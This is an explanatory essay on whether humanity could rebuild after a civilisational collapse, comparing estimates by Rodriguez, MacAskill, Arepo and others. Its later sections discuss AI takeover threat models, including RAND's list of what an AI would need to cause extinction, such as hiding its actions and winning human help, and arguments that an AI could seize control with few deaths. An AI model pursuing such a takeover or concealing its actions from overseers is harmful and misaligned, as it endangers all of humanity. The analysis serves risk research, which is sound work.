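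Rodriguez published the draft more than two years after she stopped working on it, and said she now thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

MacAskill is less worried about warming, and finds it hard to see how even seven to ten degrees could directly cause civilisation to collapse. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes the passage, in which he says that tropical farming would suffer badly, but temperate regions would suffer less and frozen land further north would thaw. He adds in his end notes that even fifteen degrees of warming would not make North America, Europe or China hot enough to kill the main food crops.

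This answers only part of Rodriguez's concern. People who are learning to farm again cannot breed new crops or import food after a bad harvest, as a rich country can. Rodriguez and MacAskill also agree that the warming would last. MacAskill's best guess is that it would hardly fade in 10,000 years. The amount of fuel people burn before the collapse matters most. If civilisation fell soon, most emissions would stop, and the survivors would live in a climate not much warmer than today's.

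### Coal for a second industrial revolution

MacAskill's confidence also depends on some fossil fuels being left. On Twitter, he made an exception for a world that has used them all up (MacAskill, 2022), and pointed to an essay by Dartnell which concludes that reindustrialising without them would be difficult. Dartnell's opinion matters here because much of the case for rebuilding otherwise draws on him.

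Humanity has not reached that point. According to MacAskill's notes, the coal near the surface in 2010 held about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than people obtained from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. One American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, holds more than half as much energy as the world used from 1800 to 1850.

Rodriguez thinks charcoal, water and wind could make up for some of the missing fuel. Researchers fitted a generator to a traditional windmill, and it produced over 50,000 kilowatt hours a year. Supporting one average European takes about 40,000, so a society without coal would need a great many windmills. She expects there to be enough resources for industry to recover once, or perhaps a few times, but not endlessly.

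### Slower and faster estimates

Florian Jehn, who reviews research on societal collapse, estimates that going from hunting and gathering to a modern developed country would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn splits the process into three stages and adds up how long each has usually taken.

The first stage, from foraging to settled farming, takes about 2,000 years, which is roughly how long archaeologists have found farming took to become established in the Near East. Jehn also uses the time populations took to recover from declines in Riris and colleagues' data as a rough guide to how long it takes to move to a more productive way of life. This comparison is weak because a farming village that regrows after a drought has not had to invent farming.

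The evidence for the second stage, from early farming to a complex pre-industrial state, is better. Wand and Hoyer (2024) used Seshat, a large database of past societies, to follow the growth of social complexity in 23 regions. Complexity rose slowly, then faster, then levelled off. The main period of growth lasted about 2,500 years. China, Egypt and the Inca lands all followed this pattern, largely independently.

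For the final stage, Jehn looked at the share of workers in farming, which began to fall in the first industrial countries around 1500. By that measure, industrialisation took about 500 years, most of them a slow build-up. China later cut its share from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could learn from countries that already had industry.

Jehn's estimate of 5,000 years assumes that rebuilding goes well, and Jehn is much less sure that it would. People lived as foragers for most of the last 200,000 years, so farming may need unusual conditions, and industry has arisen only once. Jehn thinks survivors would probably rebuild a pre-industrial society unless the collapse ruins the environment, but calls any recovery beyond that quite uncertain.

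Some readers of Rodriguez's draft thought her far too cautious. One expected survivors to go from foraging to industry in about 200 years, taking at most a century to reach something like ancient Athens and another to copy the machines they found in the ruins and in books. This commenter argued that earlier societies took so long because they had to invent everything and often saw little point in trying, whereas a ruler who knew that aircraft were possible would pay for the research. Another commenter expected most collapsed societies to be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years. A third replied that survivors would no longer have the easily reached fuel and phosphate that the twentieth century depended on.

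| Estimate | What survivors regain | Head start from goods and knowledge | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenter on Rodriguez's draft | Industry | Very large | About 200 |
| Rodriguez, hopeful | Industry | 3 to 90 times faster | 100 to 3,700 |
| Rodriguez, pessimistic | Industry | 3 to 90 times faster | 1,000 to 33,000 |
| Jehn | A modern developed country | None | 3,400 to 8,500 |

All four estimates start with foragers and differ mainly over the value of what the old civilisation leaves behind. Jehn's estimate includes no benefit from it. Dividing Jehn's 5,000 years by Rodriguez's speed-up gives about 60 to 1,800 years, which overlaps with her hopeful range and includes the commenter's two centuries.

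The other large difference is how much bad luck each estimate includes. Jehn adds up periods in which societies were already advancing and leaves out the time they might spend waiting for each advance to begin. That waiting makes up most of Rodriguez's pessimistic estimate, which is why her slowest figure is so much longer than Jehn's, even though she assumes survivors have a head start.

The 200-year estimate requires ruins and books to be nearly as useful as living teachers. The best examples of rapid progress don't show that they are. Chinese engineers could visit working factories and buy machines from abroad, and nineteenth-century Japan sent people to Europe to study its industries. Survivors of a worldwide collapse could do none of this. A few centuries is therefore a reasonable guess if some regions keep electricity and engineers, but it is very optimistic for the descendants of foragers.

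### The dangers left out

Rodriguez's odds of 97% to 99.99% are based only on natural causes of extinction, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. This simplification is fair while people are farming with hand tools and have no leftover weapons, but much less so as they approach today's technology. At a risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction in a century is about 1 in 8,700. Ord estimates the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, nearly all of it from human activity, with AI as the largest part.

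Rodriguez's estimates only cover recovery up to the return of industry, before a society would face most of these dangers. MacAskill's estimate of well over 95% is for a return to today's technology, so the survivors' descendants would face at least some of these dangers along the way. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez says her one real worry about a slow recovery is that humanity might rebuild and collapse repeatedly, perhaps through a new war with a different kind of bomb, until it eventually fails to recover.

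MacAskill argues that a collapse would be evidence that civilisations like ours are fragile, so it should raise our estimate of the risk of a second collapse after recovery. Suppose someone is 90% confident that such a civilisation has a 1% chance of collapsing in a century, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 40%. Overall, they should put the risk at about 5%. If civilisation then collapses, they should become about 82% confident in the higher figure. Once the survivors' descendants had regained today's technology, the same person should put the chance of another collapse within a century at about 33%. MacAskill chose these numbers for illustration and says more realistic ones would produce a smaller increase.

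## The view that rebuilding would not restore humanity's prospects

A rebuilt civilisation could have everything people have today and still be less likely to last. Its members would face the time of perils again, including nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced AI, and they might have less coal, phosphorus and copper than people had the first time. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even a recoverable collapse may accompany an existential catastrophe, such as humanity's permanent disempowerment. On this view, whether a collapse was existential depends on how much it reduced the chance of a lasting, flourishing future.

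MacAskill and Arepo have each built a simple mathematical model of the loss to humanity's prospects. In both models, humanity has to face the same dangers more than once, and in Arepo's it also faces them for longer.

### Facing the dangers again

MacAskill posted his model in December 2025 as a working draft, and said he had relied very heavily on AI to turn the basic idea into a draft in about a day. The model deals with catastrophic setbacks, which he defines as catastrophes that set civilisation's technology back by at least 100 years. Humanity might develop superintelligence safely, and then a pandemic or a nuclear war might wreck the AI systems and the industry that supports them. The survivors' descendants would have to develop advanced AI again, and this time it might go wrong. MacAskill calls this extra danger "Sisyphus risk", after the man in Greek myth who had to keep rolling the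 same boulder uphill.

In his model, *p* is the chance that humanity's first run through the time of perils ends in an existential catastrophe, and *q* is the chance of a catastrophic setback if it doesn't. (In the earlier example of an engineered disease, the same letters stood for chances of a good future.) For simplicity, he assumes that the rerun has the same risk as the first run, though the actual risk could be higher or lower.

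An existential catastrophe can then happen in two ways. Humanity may fail in the first run, with probability *p*. Or it may get through the first run, suffer a setback and fail in the rerun, with probability (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*. Adding these gives

chance of existential catastrophe = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*

MacAskill sets *p* at Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, about 17%, and supposes *q* is 10%. The extra risk is 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, about 1.4 percentage points, which raises the total from 17% to 18.4%.

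There could also be several setbacks. Let *E* be the chance that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe, however many runs it takes. Each setback returns civilisation to the start, where it faces *E* again, so

*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qE*

Moving the terms with *E* to one side and dividing gives

*E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*)

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 50%, *E* is 0.10/0.55, or about 18%. The possibility of repeated setbacks nearly doubles the risk, whereas the possibility of a single setback would raise it only to 14.5%. As *q* approaches 100%, so does *E*, even if each run is fairly safe, because civilisation keeps repeating the dangerous period until it fails.

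Counting setbacks can greatly change how much a particular danger matters. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1% over the next century. MacAskill supposes a 5% chance of a nuclear war that causes a setback after advanced AI arrives, and a 10% existential risk in the rerun. That adds about 0.5 percentage points to the risk from nuclear war, making it six times as large as the direct risk alone. Preventing setbacks is still usually less valuable than making each run safer. If the existential risk in each run (*p*) and the chance of a setback (*q*) are both 10%, cutting *p* by one percentage point reduces total existential risk (*E*) ten times as much as cutting *q* by one point.

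One objection is that a safe superintelligence would prevent any later setbacks, such as pandemics and wars. MacAskill thinks this is too optimistic, because several rival countries might control superintelligent systems, and AI might help people make biological weapons before anyone had built good defences.

Some readers of the draft questioned the 100-year threshold. A ten-year setback could force a rerun if it came soon after the first superintelligence, while a 100-year setback might not if it came several centuries later. They suggested basing the threshold instead on whether civilisation had fallen back to a point before it had safe superintelligence.

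### When AI causes the collapse

MacAskill's model covers setbacks after humanity has made a successful transition to advanced AI. If AI itself causes the collapse, humanity has usually not made that transition, and it has less to lose.

Suppose that each run carries a 17% risk, that survivors are certain to rebuild, and that there is at most one setback. If a civilisation collapsed after getting through the danger, its chance of a good future would fall from nearly 100% to 83%. If it collapsed during its first run, billions of people might die, but the survivors' descendants would have an 83% chance of a good future, the same as humanity had when that run began.

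MacAskill's list of possible setbacks includes a failed AI takeover, in which people defeat the AI systems but the conflict destroys the power grid or leads to nuclear war. The formula for repeated setbacks can include a failed takeover during the first transition, because the timing of a setback within a run doesn't affect the result. But under the formula, the survivors still start with the same odds as before. Anyone arguing that an AI-caused collapse would leave humanity worse off than it was at the start has to explain why the second attempt would go worse than the first.

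Rebuilding might not restore humanity's prospects because the new society might have worse values. MacAskill thinks the present world is unusually liberal and democratic, so a society that redeveloped modern technology would probably be less so. He admits that his case is not very strong and that people have obvious reasons to be biased towards their own society. If he is right, the rebuilt civilisation could avoid every existential catastrophe and still have a worse future. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, allows for this possibility because it rejects the idea that reducing existential risk is all that matters for the long term. That idea would hold if every likely future were either extremely good or almost worthless, but many could fall in between.

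Arepo offers a different reason, which is that earlier civilisations will have used up the resources that are easiest to get.

### The fruit-picking model

In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Arepo (2025) imagines a civilisation that gets all its food from a very tall apple tree. People pick the lowest apples first and invent longer ladders to reach the rest. If the civilisation falls and its people forget how to make ladders, their descendants will find only bare branches within reach. Real civilisations also start with the coal and ores that are easiest to extract, so Arepo expects each one to progress more slowly than the last.

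In the model, a civilisation in its time of perils has the same chance, *r*, of causing its own collapse every year. It needs *N* years to become safe, which for Arepo means spreading to other stars. The chance of avoiding collapse in any one year is 1 − *r*, so the chance of avoiding it for *N* years in a row is (1 − *r*)^*N*.

Friction is the factor by which each collapse slows later progress. If friction is 2, the second civilisation needs twice as many years as the first and the third needs four times as many. Counting the present civilisation as number 1, the chance that civilisation number *k* becomes safe without collapsing is

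(1 − *r*)^(*N* × friction^(*k* − 1))

Suppose that the annual risk of catastrophe during the time of perils, *r*, is 0.1%, and that the period's length, *N*, is 120 years. The present civilisation entered the time of perils in 1945, so it has about 40 years left and a 96% chance of getting through them. After a collapse, the second civilisation would have to get through all 120 years.

| Friction | Years the second civilisation needs | Its chance of becoming safe | Cost of the collapse (extinction = 1) |
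|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no slowing) | 120 | 89% | 0.07 |
| 1.4 | 170 | 84% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 480 | 62% | 0.35 |
| 16 | 1,920 | 15% | 0.84 |

Extinction would reduce the 96% chance to zero. A collapse with friction of 16 would reduce it to 15%, a loss of 81 percentage points. By this measure, a collapse from which people regain all their dangerous technology can be 84% as bad as extinction (81/96). The figure covers only the effect on the long-term future, not the deaths in the collapse itself. It also assumes that survivors are certain to reach the time of perils again, and any chance that they would not would make the loss larger.

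The first row shows that some of the loss has nothing to do with resources, because the second civilisation has to live through the equivalent of the years from 1945 to 2025, which the present one has already survived. If the annual risk is high, most of the loss comes from starting again. At 1.6% a year, the present civilisation has a 52% chance of surviving its remaining 40 years, but a second civilisation with no friction has only a 14% chance of surviving 120. The loss from the collapse is then 73% of the loss from extinction. Friction of 1.4 reduces the second civilisation's chance to 6% and raises the loss to 88%.

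These figures leave out the possibility that a third civilisation might succeed if the second also collapses. Suppose people rebuild after every collapse. With an annual risk of 0.1% and friction of 1.4, the chance that one of the later civilisations becomes safe is more than 99.9%, so the first collapse causes almost no loss. With friction of 16, the third civilisation would need more than 30,000 years and would have virtually no chance, so the loss stays at about 0.84. With low friction, a collapse is nearly as bad as extinction only if the annual risk is high or people may fail to rebuild.

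Arepo says that "nothing and everything is an existential risk" on this model. Survivors always keep some chance of a good future, so no single collapse destroys humanity's potential outright, but a few collapses can reduce that chance to almost nothing. In an earlier post, *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, Arepo argued that classing events as either existential or not treats a question of degree as a yes-or-no question. By Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, a collapse that removed 0.84 of expected value would still be an existential catastrophe.

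### Would scarcity slow progress?

Arepo based the three values of friction loosely on how much energy different sources return for each unit of energy used to obtain it. A value of 1.4 represents a world with one main shortage that isn't severe. A value of 4 represents several shortages that worsen one another, such as a lack of both fossil fuels and fertiliser. At 16, people might depend mostly on solar power no better than today's, in a damaged climate and short of several important minerals. Arepo thinks friction could reasonably be even higher, but calls it extremely hard to estimate.

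**Fossil fuels.** In end notes quoted by Arepo, MacAskill puts the chance of recovery after a very severe catastrophe at 95% or more, but at less than 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. *The 1000 GtC coal question* reports that better knowledge of the world's coal deposits reduced estimates of recoverable reserves by two-thirds over two decades.

Much of the remaining fossil fuel may stay in the ground if countries change to cleaner energy. Clover (2022), in a review of *What We Owe the Future*, notes that MacAskill justifies decarbonisation partly as a way to leave fuel for survivors, and expects many people to find this absurd or too abstract. A commenter on *Should we buy coal mines?*, an essay about keeping coal in the ground, roughly estimated a 5% chance that industry would never return after a collapse, and guessed that doubling the remaining fossil fuels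 would cut that risk by only a twentieth, or a quarter of a percentage point.

According to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, Dartnell thinks the best hope if no fossil fuels were left is a small population that burns wood for fuel and gets its electricity from renewable sources. It would also need to know how to build efficient steam turbines and engines.

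Old solar panels would not help for long. *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* reports Dartnell's point that their output falls by about 1% a year, and that making new ones requires processes similar to those used to make computer chips. He is more hopeful about charcoal, which Brazil already uses to supply industry with raw materials.

Most of this evidence is about whether survivors could industrialise again. Friction in Arepo's model applies later, when a society already has the technology to destroy itself. By then it would probably have hydroelectric dams and perhaps nuclear power. Michael Dickens replied to Arepo that the apple tree parable shows why the tall ladders would be hard to rebuild, but that people would be all right once they had them. Arepo accepted this weakness in the parable but still expects later progress to be slower. If each unit of energy takes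 more effort to get, people have less left for everything else. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much it would slow a society with roughly today's technology.

Crops need phosphorus, and modern farming washes much of it into the sea, where it is too thinly spread to collect. Arepo has guessed that reserves would run out around the second or third time people rebuilt. Rodriguez thinks there is enough to sustain farming for at least several centuries. Survivors could start by spreading crushed animal bones on their fields, and later treat the bones with sulphuric acid so that crops absorb the phosphorus more easily.

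Sulphuric acid, for example, would be harder to make after a collapse because people have already taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits. Rodriguez explains that survivors could make the same acid by roasting pyrite, or fool's gold, but this would take more work and much more knowledge of chemistry. A rebuilt society with modern chemistry should find the extra steps much less of a burden.

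Kirsch (2020) says in *Running out?* that, unlike fossil fuels, virtually all the metal people have ever mined is still available. Survivors might find it easier to take copper from old buildings than to mine it from poor ores.

Arepo replies that this supply of metal would be small and would not last. Much of it might corrode within about 500 years, and scrap is scattered over huge areas, unlike ore, which is concentrated in mines. Recycling also loses some metal each time. If each round lost 5%, a society that recycled its metal every ten years would lose about half of it after 13 rounds, or 130 years.

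The evidence for rapid loss is weak. For the 500-year figure, Arepo cites the writer Alan Weisman's description of an abandoned suburb, but in it aluminium dishwasher parts and stainless steel pans still lie among the trees after 500 years. Rodriguez expects some iron and steel objects to last for thousands of years. The recycling estimate assumes that people melt everything down every decade and mine no new ore, but the steel in a bridge might stay there for a century. According to one of Arepo's own sources, most of the metal lost in processing ends up in slag, and people can recover it by using more energy.

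Rodriguez gives a range of 0.5 to 1.5 for the effect of natural resources and leftover goods on the speed of reindustrialisation, which allows a rough check on friction. Half the speed means friction of 2. At 1.5 times the speed, friction is about 0.67, in which case the second civilisation would progress faster than the first. In Arepo's model, with an annual risk of 0.1% and *N* of 120 years, these values give the second civilisation a chance of between 79% and 92%. The loss from the collapse would be between 0.04 and 0.18 times the loss from an extinction.

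Her range is a guess about the return of industry, so it may not apply to the later stages that Arepo is interested in. But friction of 16 would mean a second civilisation progressed at one-sixteenth of the first one's speed, eight times slower than her most pessimistic figure. The evidence on coal, phosphorus and metals does not support such a severe slowdown after a single collapse.

Surviving knowledge could reduce friction further. If *N* is 120 years, the first 80 cover technology that people had already developed by 2025. If a rebuilt society could still read about that technology, which is far from certain, it would have to work things out for itself only in the last 40 years.

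### The choice of numbers

Arepo acknowledges that the other figures are rough. The 120 years is double Elon Musk's estimate of how long it would take to build a colony on Mars. An alternative of 155 years comes from a forecasting site where people gave roughly even odds of a self-sustaining Mars colony by 2100, and one of 360 years comes from the more cautious answers in a poll of five people. The first two figures fit the model's own standard of safety poorly, because a colony on Mars falls far short of settling other stars.

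The lower annual risks, 0.1% and 0.3%, come from adding up published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI. For the highest, 1.6%, Arepo used the history of near misses with nuclear weapons:

- President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Taking the lower figure leaves a two-thirds chance of avoiding it.
- During the same crisis, three officers on a Soviet submarine had to agree before it could launch a nuclear weapon, and only Vasily Arkhipov refused. If each had a one-in-three chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would do so was about 70%.
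- In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to report an apparent American attack, which was a false alarm. Arepo assumes a 50% chance that someone else would have reported it and a 50% chance that the Soviet leadership would then have launched, which leaves a 75% chance of peace.

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 35% chance of getting through the 80 years since 1945 without a nuclear war, or a risk of about 1.3% a year. Arepo raises the annual figure to 1.6% to allow for other near misses and dangers. The calculation probably counts some risk twice, because Kennedy's estimate for the whole crisis should already include events such as a launch from a submarine.

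Dickens objects that the comparison with extinction depends entirely on numbers like these, and he suspects that extinction is still a much more important risk. Arepo replies that nobody has given good reasons for assuming that friction and annual risk are low, and offers an interactive graph so that readers can try their own values. Arepo also argues, more modestly, that a 1% to 2% annual risk of collapse would mean roughly a 20% to 35% chance of one within 20 years. If each collapse reduced the chance of a good future by a tenth, the expected loss would be 2% to 3.5% of humanity's prospects. That is far less than the most pessimistic estimates of the risk from AI but more than some optimistic ones.

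Computer simulations have not yet settled the matter. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten imagined futures over 1,000 years. In its model, a society uses up its resources at a steady rate and collapses when they run out or when a random disaster strikes. After a pause, it regains a fraction of its original resources and starts again. In one scenario, a society that regained 15% or less went through three cycles of collapse and recovery, while one that regained 60% went through only one.

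In most of the scenarios that ended in collapse, the rate at which resources were depleted and the fraction regained affected the results more than anything else Blanco and colleagues tested. This is partly because they built the model so that running out of resources always causes a collapse. They also say they chose many of the model's values to fit the scenarios and did not base them on observation.

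Another objection is that advanced AI might make the calculation irrelevant. Arepo accepts this for anyone who is confident that AI will arrive within about a decade, kill everyone if it goes wrong, and solve every other problem if it goes well. But if AI caused a collapse without killing everyone, for instance by triggering a nuclear launch or shutting down communications, the survivors' prospects would still matter.

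Arepo's model is less suited to what happens when those survivors develop AI again. In the model, danger builds up every year, so a civilisation that takes 16 times as long faces 16 times as many years of risk. This is reasonable for nuclear war, which could break out in any year that the weapons exist. But much of the danger from AI may come from building the first superintelligence. If that step carries a 10% risk, the risk is the same whether people reach it after 100 years or 1,600, and slower progress might give them more time to prepare. Scarcity would leave people exposed to nuclear war for longer before they built superintelligence, but it would not make AI itself more dangerous.

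## Whether enough people would survive

People can rebuild only if enough of them live through the collapse and the hard years that follow. Rodriguez, in a 2020 study of whether a collapse would lead to extinction within a generation or so, estimates that 100 to 1,000 people could repopulate the Earth, given a reasonable balance of men and women. She points out that the ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their numbers grew quickly despite unusually high rates of some inherited diseases.

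A commenter traces Rodriguez's lower figure to a paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who notes that groups of about seventy people seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas, though those settlers already knew how to live off the land and sea. Another commenter objects that genetic diversity isn't enough, since a few hundred people with good genes could still die in a drought or an epidemic. Rodriguez's other estimates allow for this. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, because growing food would be difficult and a run of bad luck could kill the few groups left.

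### Whether AI could kill everyone

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, published a study for RAND, an American research organisation, on whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

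Vermeer's team looked at three ways an AI might cause human extinction. Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fallout could not cover all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Engineered diseases were a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team concluded that a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would then be communities that cut themselves off. The third possibility was deliberate damage to the climate. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles, but a large enough release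 of much stronger greenhouse gases might leave none.

The team therefore described two possible routes to extinction, though they thought either would be immensely difficult and that neither could happen by accident. An AI would need four things to succeed:

- a goal that involved human extinction
- control of the physical systems that pose the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to win people's help and hide its actions for long enough
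- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

The last requirement is especially important for recovery. Vermeer explains that killing everyone would take further action after society had begun to collapse. An AI that failed along with the power grid could not take that action, so people are most likely to survive a collapse that also stops AI from working. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to the study, AI could cause considerable devastation without wiping people out.

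### Taking control with few deaths

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to reduce such risks, thinks RAND asked the wrong question. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that taking power over a population requires only breaking its ability to resist. In 1940, the Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000. At the same rate, an AI could take control of the world by killing about a million people, and it would then have as long as it needed if it later set out to kill everyone.

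The Observatory also objects that an advanced AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND chose, and might manipulate or hire people. A commenter defends RAND's narrow focus on techniques that could cause extinction, and says the Observatory's reply should have included a concrete example of another. The commenter also doubts that control would make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The Observatory answers that a ruler can order some people to kill others, as the history of genocide shows. The Dutch case supports this, since the Nazis murdered about 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands during the occupation, many times the number who died in the bombing.

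RAND's findings help assess a single catastrophe caused by an AI that then stops working. If such an AI set off a nuclear war, far more people would probably survive than the species needs to continue. But the study did not cover what the survivors could rebuild, and it is much less informative about an AI that remains in power.

The Observatory is right that a takeover might need few deaths. If nearly everyone survived, there would be plenty of people to run farms and factories, but recovery would depend on what the AI allowed. The Netherlands regained its freedom after five years of German occupation because foreign armies defeated Germany, whereas no outside army would be left to help after a worldwide takeover. The claim that extinction could follow at any time holds only if the AI would want it and could keep control for long enough.

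### What would happen to the survivors

Rodriguez studies what happens after an initial catastrophe. She imagines three such catastrophes and judges how likely each is to lead fairly directly to extinction, excluding later disasters with separate causes.

| Share of people killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to buildings, roads or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
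| 90% | 800 million | Severe damage to infrastructure, and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely (1–10%) |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Severe damage to infrastructure, and a worse nuclear winter | Fairly unlikely |

In one sentence of her discussion of the worst case, she calls extinction "fairly likely", but this is a slip, as a commenter noticed. She calls it fairly unlikely in both her summary and her final judgement.

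Rodriguez is optimistic partly because many people already know how to grow their own food. One to two billion people live by subsistence farming, and she expects at least a tenth of them to keep the land, seeds and tools they need. City dwellers would have to learn to feed themselves. They could fail, as the Franklin expedition did, whose hundred or so men slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But survivors would have knives, lighters, plastic sheeting and survival manuals. Rodriguez found that one popular manual contained most of the knowledge that would have saved several lost expeditions.

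Survivors could also live for a while on what was left in shops and grain stores. She estimates that these supplies would feed billions of people for a few months to a year, or hundreds of millions for perhaps a decade. With 800,000 survivors, the food would spoil before it ran out.

A nuclear winter would make farming impossible in much of the world, but some places would suffer less. According to the models Rodriguez cites, a war between the United States and Russia would cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30 degrees Celsius and the Southern by 5 to 10. People in Australia and New Zealand might still grow crops, and coastal groups elsewhere could fish. David Denkenberger directs ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after global disasters. He also expects humanity to survive, though he thinks the chance of extinction is not negligible.

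These estimates are rough. Rodriguez spent only an hour or two on some of the most important questions, including whether survivors would fight, and she calls the study a first step. Some of her assumptions are pessimistic. She doubts that the first catastrophe would cause a worldwide collapse, but if it did, she would expect fighting over food to reduce four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. One commenter strongly disagrees, arguing that the surviving half of the population could farm the better half of the land and run the better half of the power stations. Another replies that workers would stay at home for fear of catching the disease.

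### Why many small groups are hard to wipe out

Survivors would probably be living in many separate groups, and Rodriguez thinks this would protect the species. Suppose there are *n* groups and each has a chance *f* of dying out. If what happens to one group has no bearing on the others, then

chance of extinction = *f*^*n*

If 800,000 people lived in 800 groups of 1,000, extinction would be unlikely even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group would die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction would rise to 45%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too pessimistic for groups of that size. At 90%, the highest figure she finds believable, the chance of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000. For eight groups of 100,000, her highest figure is 80%, which gives a 17% chance of extinction.

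A group of ten people would be too small to last on its own. If the survivors of the worst catastrophe lived in such bands, spread evenly over the world's land, Rodriguez calculates that each would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. The calculation ignores mountains and oceans. She thinks most bands would meet within a generation because they would gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and could signal with fires or home-made radios. They might avoid one another for a few years out of fear of disease or violence, but she expects them to join together eventually because of the advantages of living together.

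A commenter points out that she applies her formula to the wrong populations in the first two cases. She uses the four billion and 800 million people alive just after the catastrophe, although she expects many of them to die in the fighting and famine that follow. Using the later populations would raise her estimates of extinction risk somewhat. The mistake probably matters little, since the third calculation starts with only 800,000 people and still gives a low risk of extinction for most arrangements. But she expects drought, disease and other shocks to reduce those 800,000 to tens of thousands, which is close to the range where she thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival.

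### If the AI is still hostile

Rodriguez's conclusions apply well to an AI-caused collapse that leaves no AI working. In the earlier example of an engineered disease that kills 90% of people, the survivors would be better off than those in her second case because they would have undamaged cities and a normal climate. Her conclusions are much less reliable if a hostile AI is still hunting people.

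The independence of the groups would be the first assumption to fail. A drought in Chile does not make one in Tasmania much more likely, but an AI that can find and kill one hidden community can probably find others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an AI both wants to kill all the survivors and is able to. Call this chance *c*. Then

chance of extinction = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*^*n*

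If 800 groups of survivors each have an independent 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 3,000. Adding a 10% chance that a single cause kills every group raises the total risk to about 10%, and dividing the survivors into more groups would hardly reduce it. Wiblin and Harris' interview with Rodriguez emphasises that things would have to go wrong everywhere at once, including on both islands of New Zealand, in Tasmania and in South America. But a deliberate attacker could target these places one after another.

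Uneven damage would also protect people less. After a nuclear war, people might survive in the Southern Hemisphere because few bombs fell there, but an AI could next attack wherever people were doing best. It could also shorten the grace period by destroying the grain stores. Small bands would need fires, radios and meeting places to find one another, and these would help an AI find them. People might have to stay hidden in groups too small to last, and the fear that kept them apart would not fade as it would after an epidemic.

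Rodriguez expects fighting to die down once there is enough food for everyone left, because by then fighting would be more dangerous than sharing. Commenters doubt this even for humans, who also fight for revenge or because they fear that someone else will strike first. An AI that did not need food would have no reason to stop fighting once there was enough of it. Rodriguez also doubts that survivors who could barely feed themselves could use weapons of mass destruction. That is reasonable, but it does not apply to an AI with working factories.

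It is uncertain how far an AI could reach. The RAND study assumed that an AI would need many capable robots to attack with disease. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that millions of widely used robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". One of Rodriguez's commenters thinks she overstates the danger from today's weapons, and that most of the remaining risk comes from future wars with vastly larger arsenals, including robotic weapons that hunt down survivors. Such machines would still need power and spare parts, so they would endanger scattered groups only as long as the AI could supply both.

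Some forecasters have argued that an AI might also ignore survivors until they tried to rebuild industry. In that case, most of Rodriguez's reasoning about survival would still hold.

### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

Forecasters have estimated how likely AI is to kill a large part of humanity or cause extinction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts on particular dangers debated with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives the median forecasts for all causes. The figures for AI alone come from the same tournament.

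| Forecast for 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all causes | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, all causes | 9% | 1% |
| AI experts, AI alone | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, AI alone | 2.1% | 0.38% |

Both groups thought that an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors. Dividing the second column by the first suggests that about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction on the experts' figures, and a little under a fifth on the superforecasters'. These fractions are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Individual forecasts also varied enormously. The middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts for AI extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

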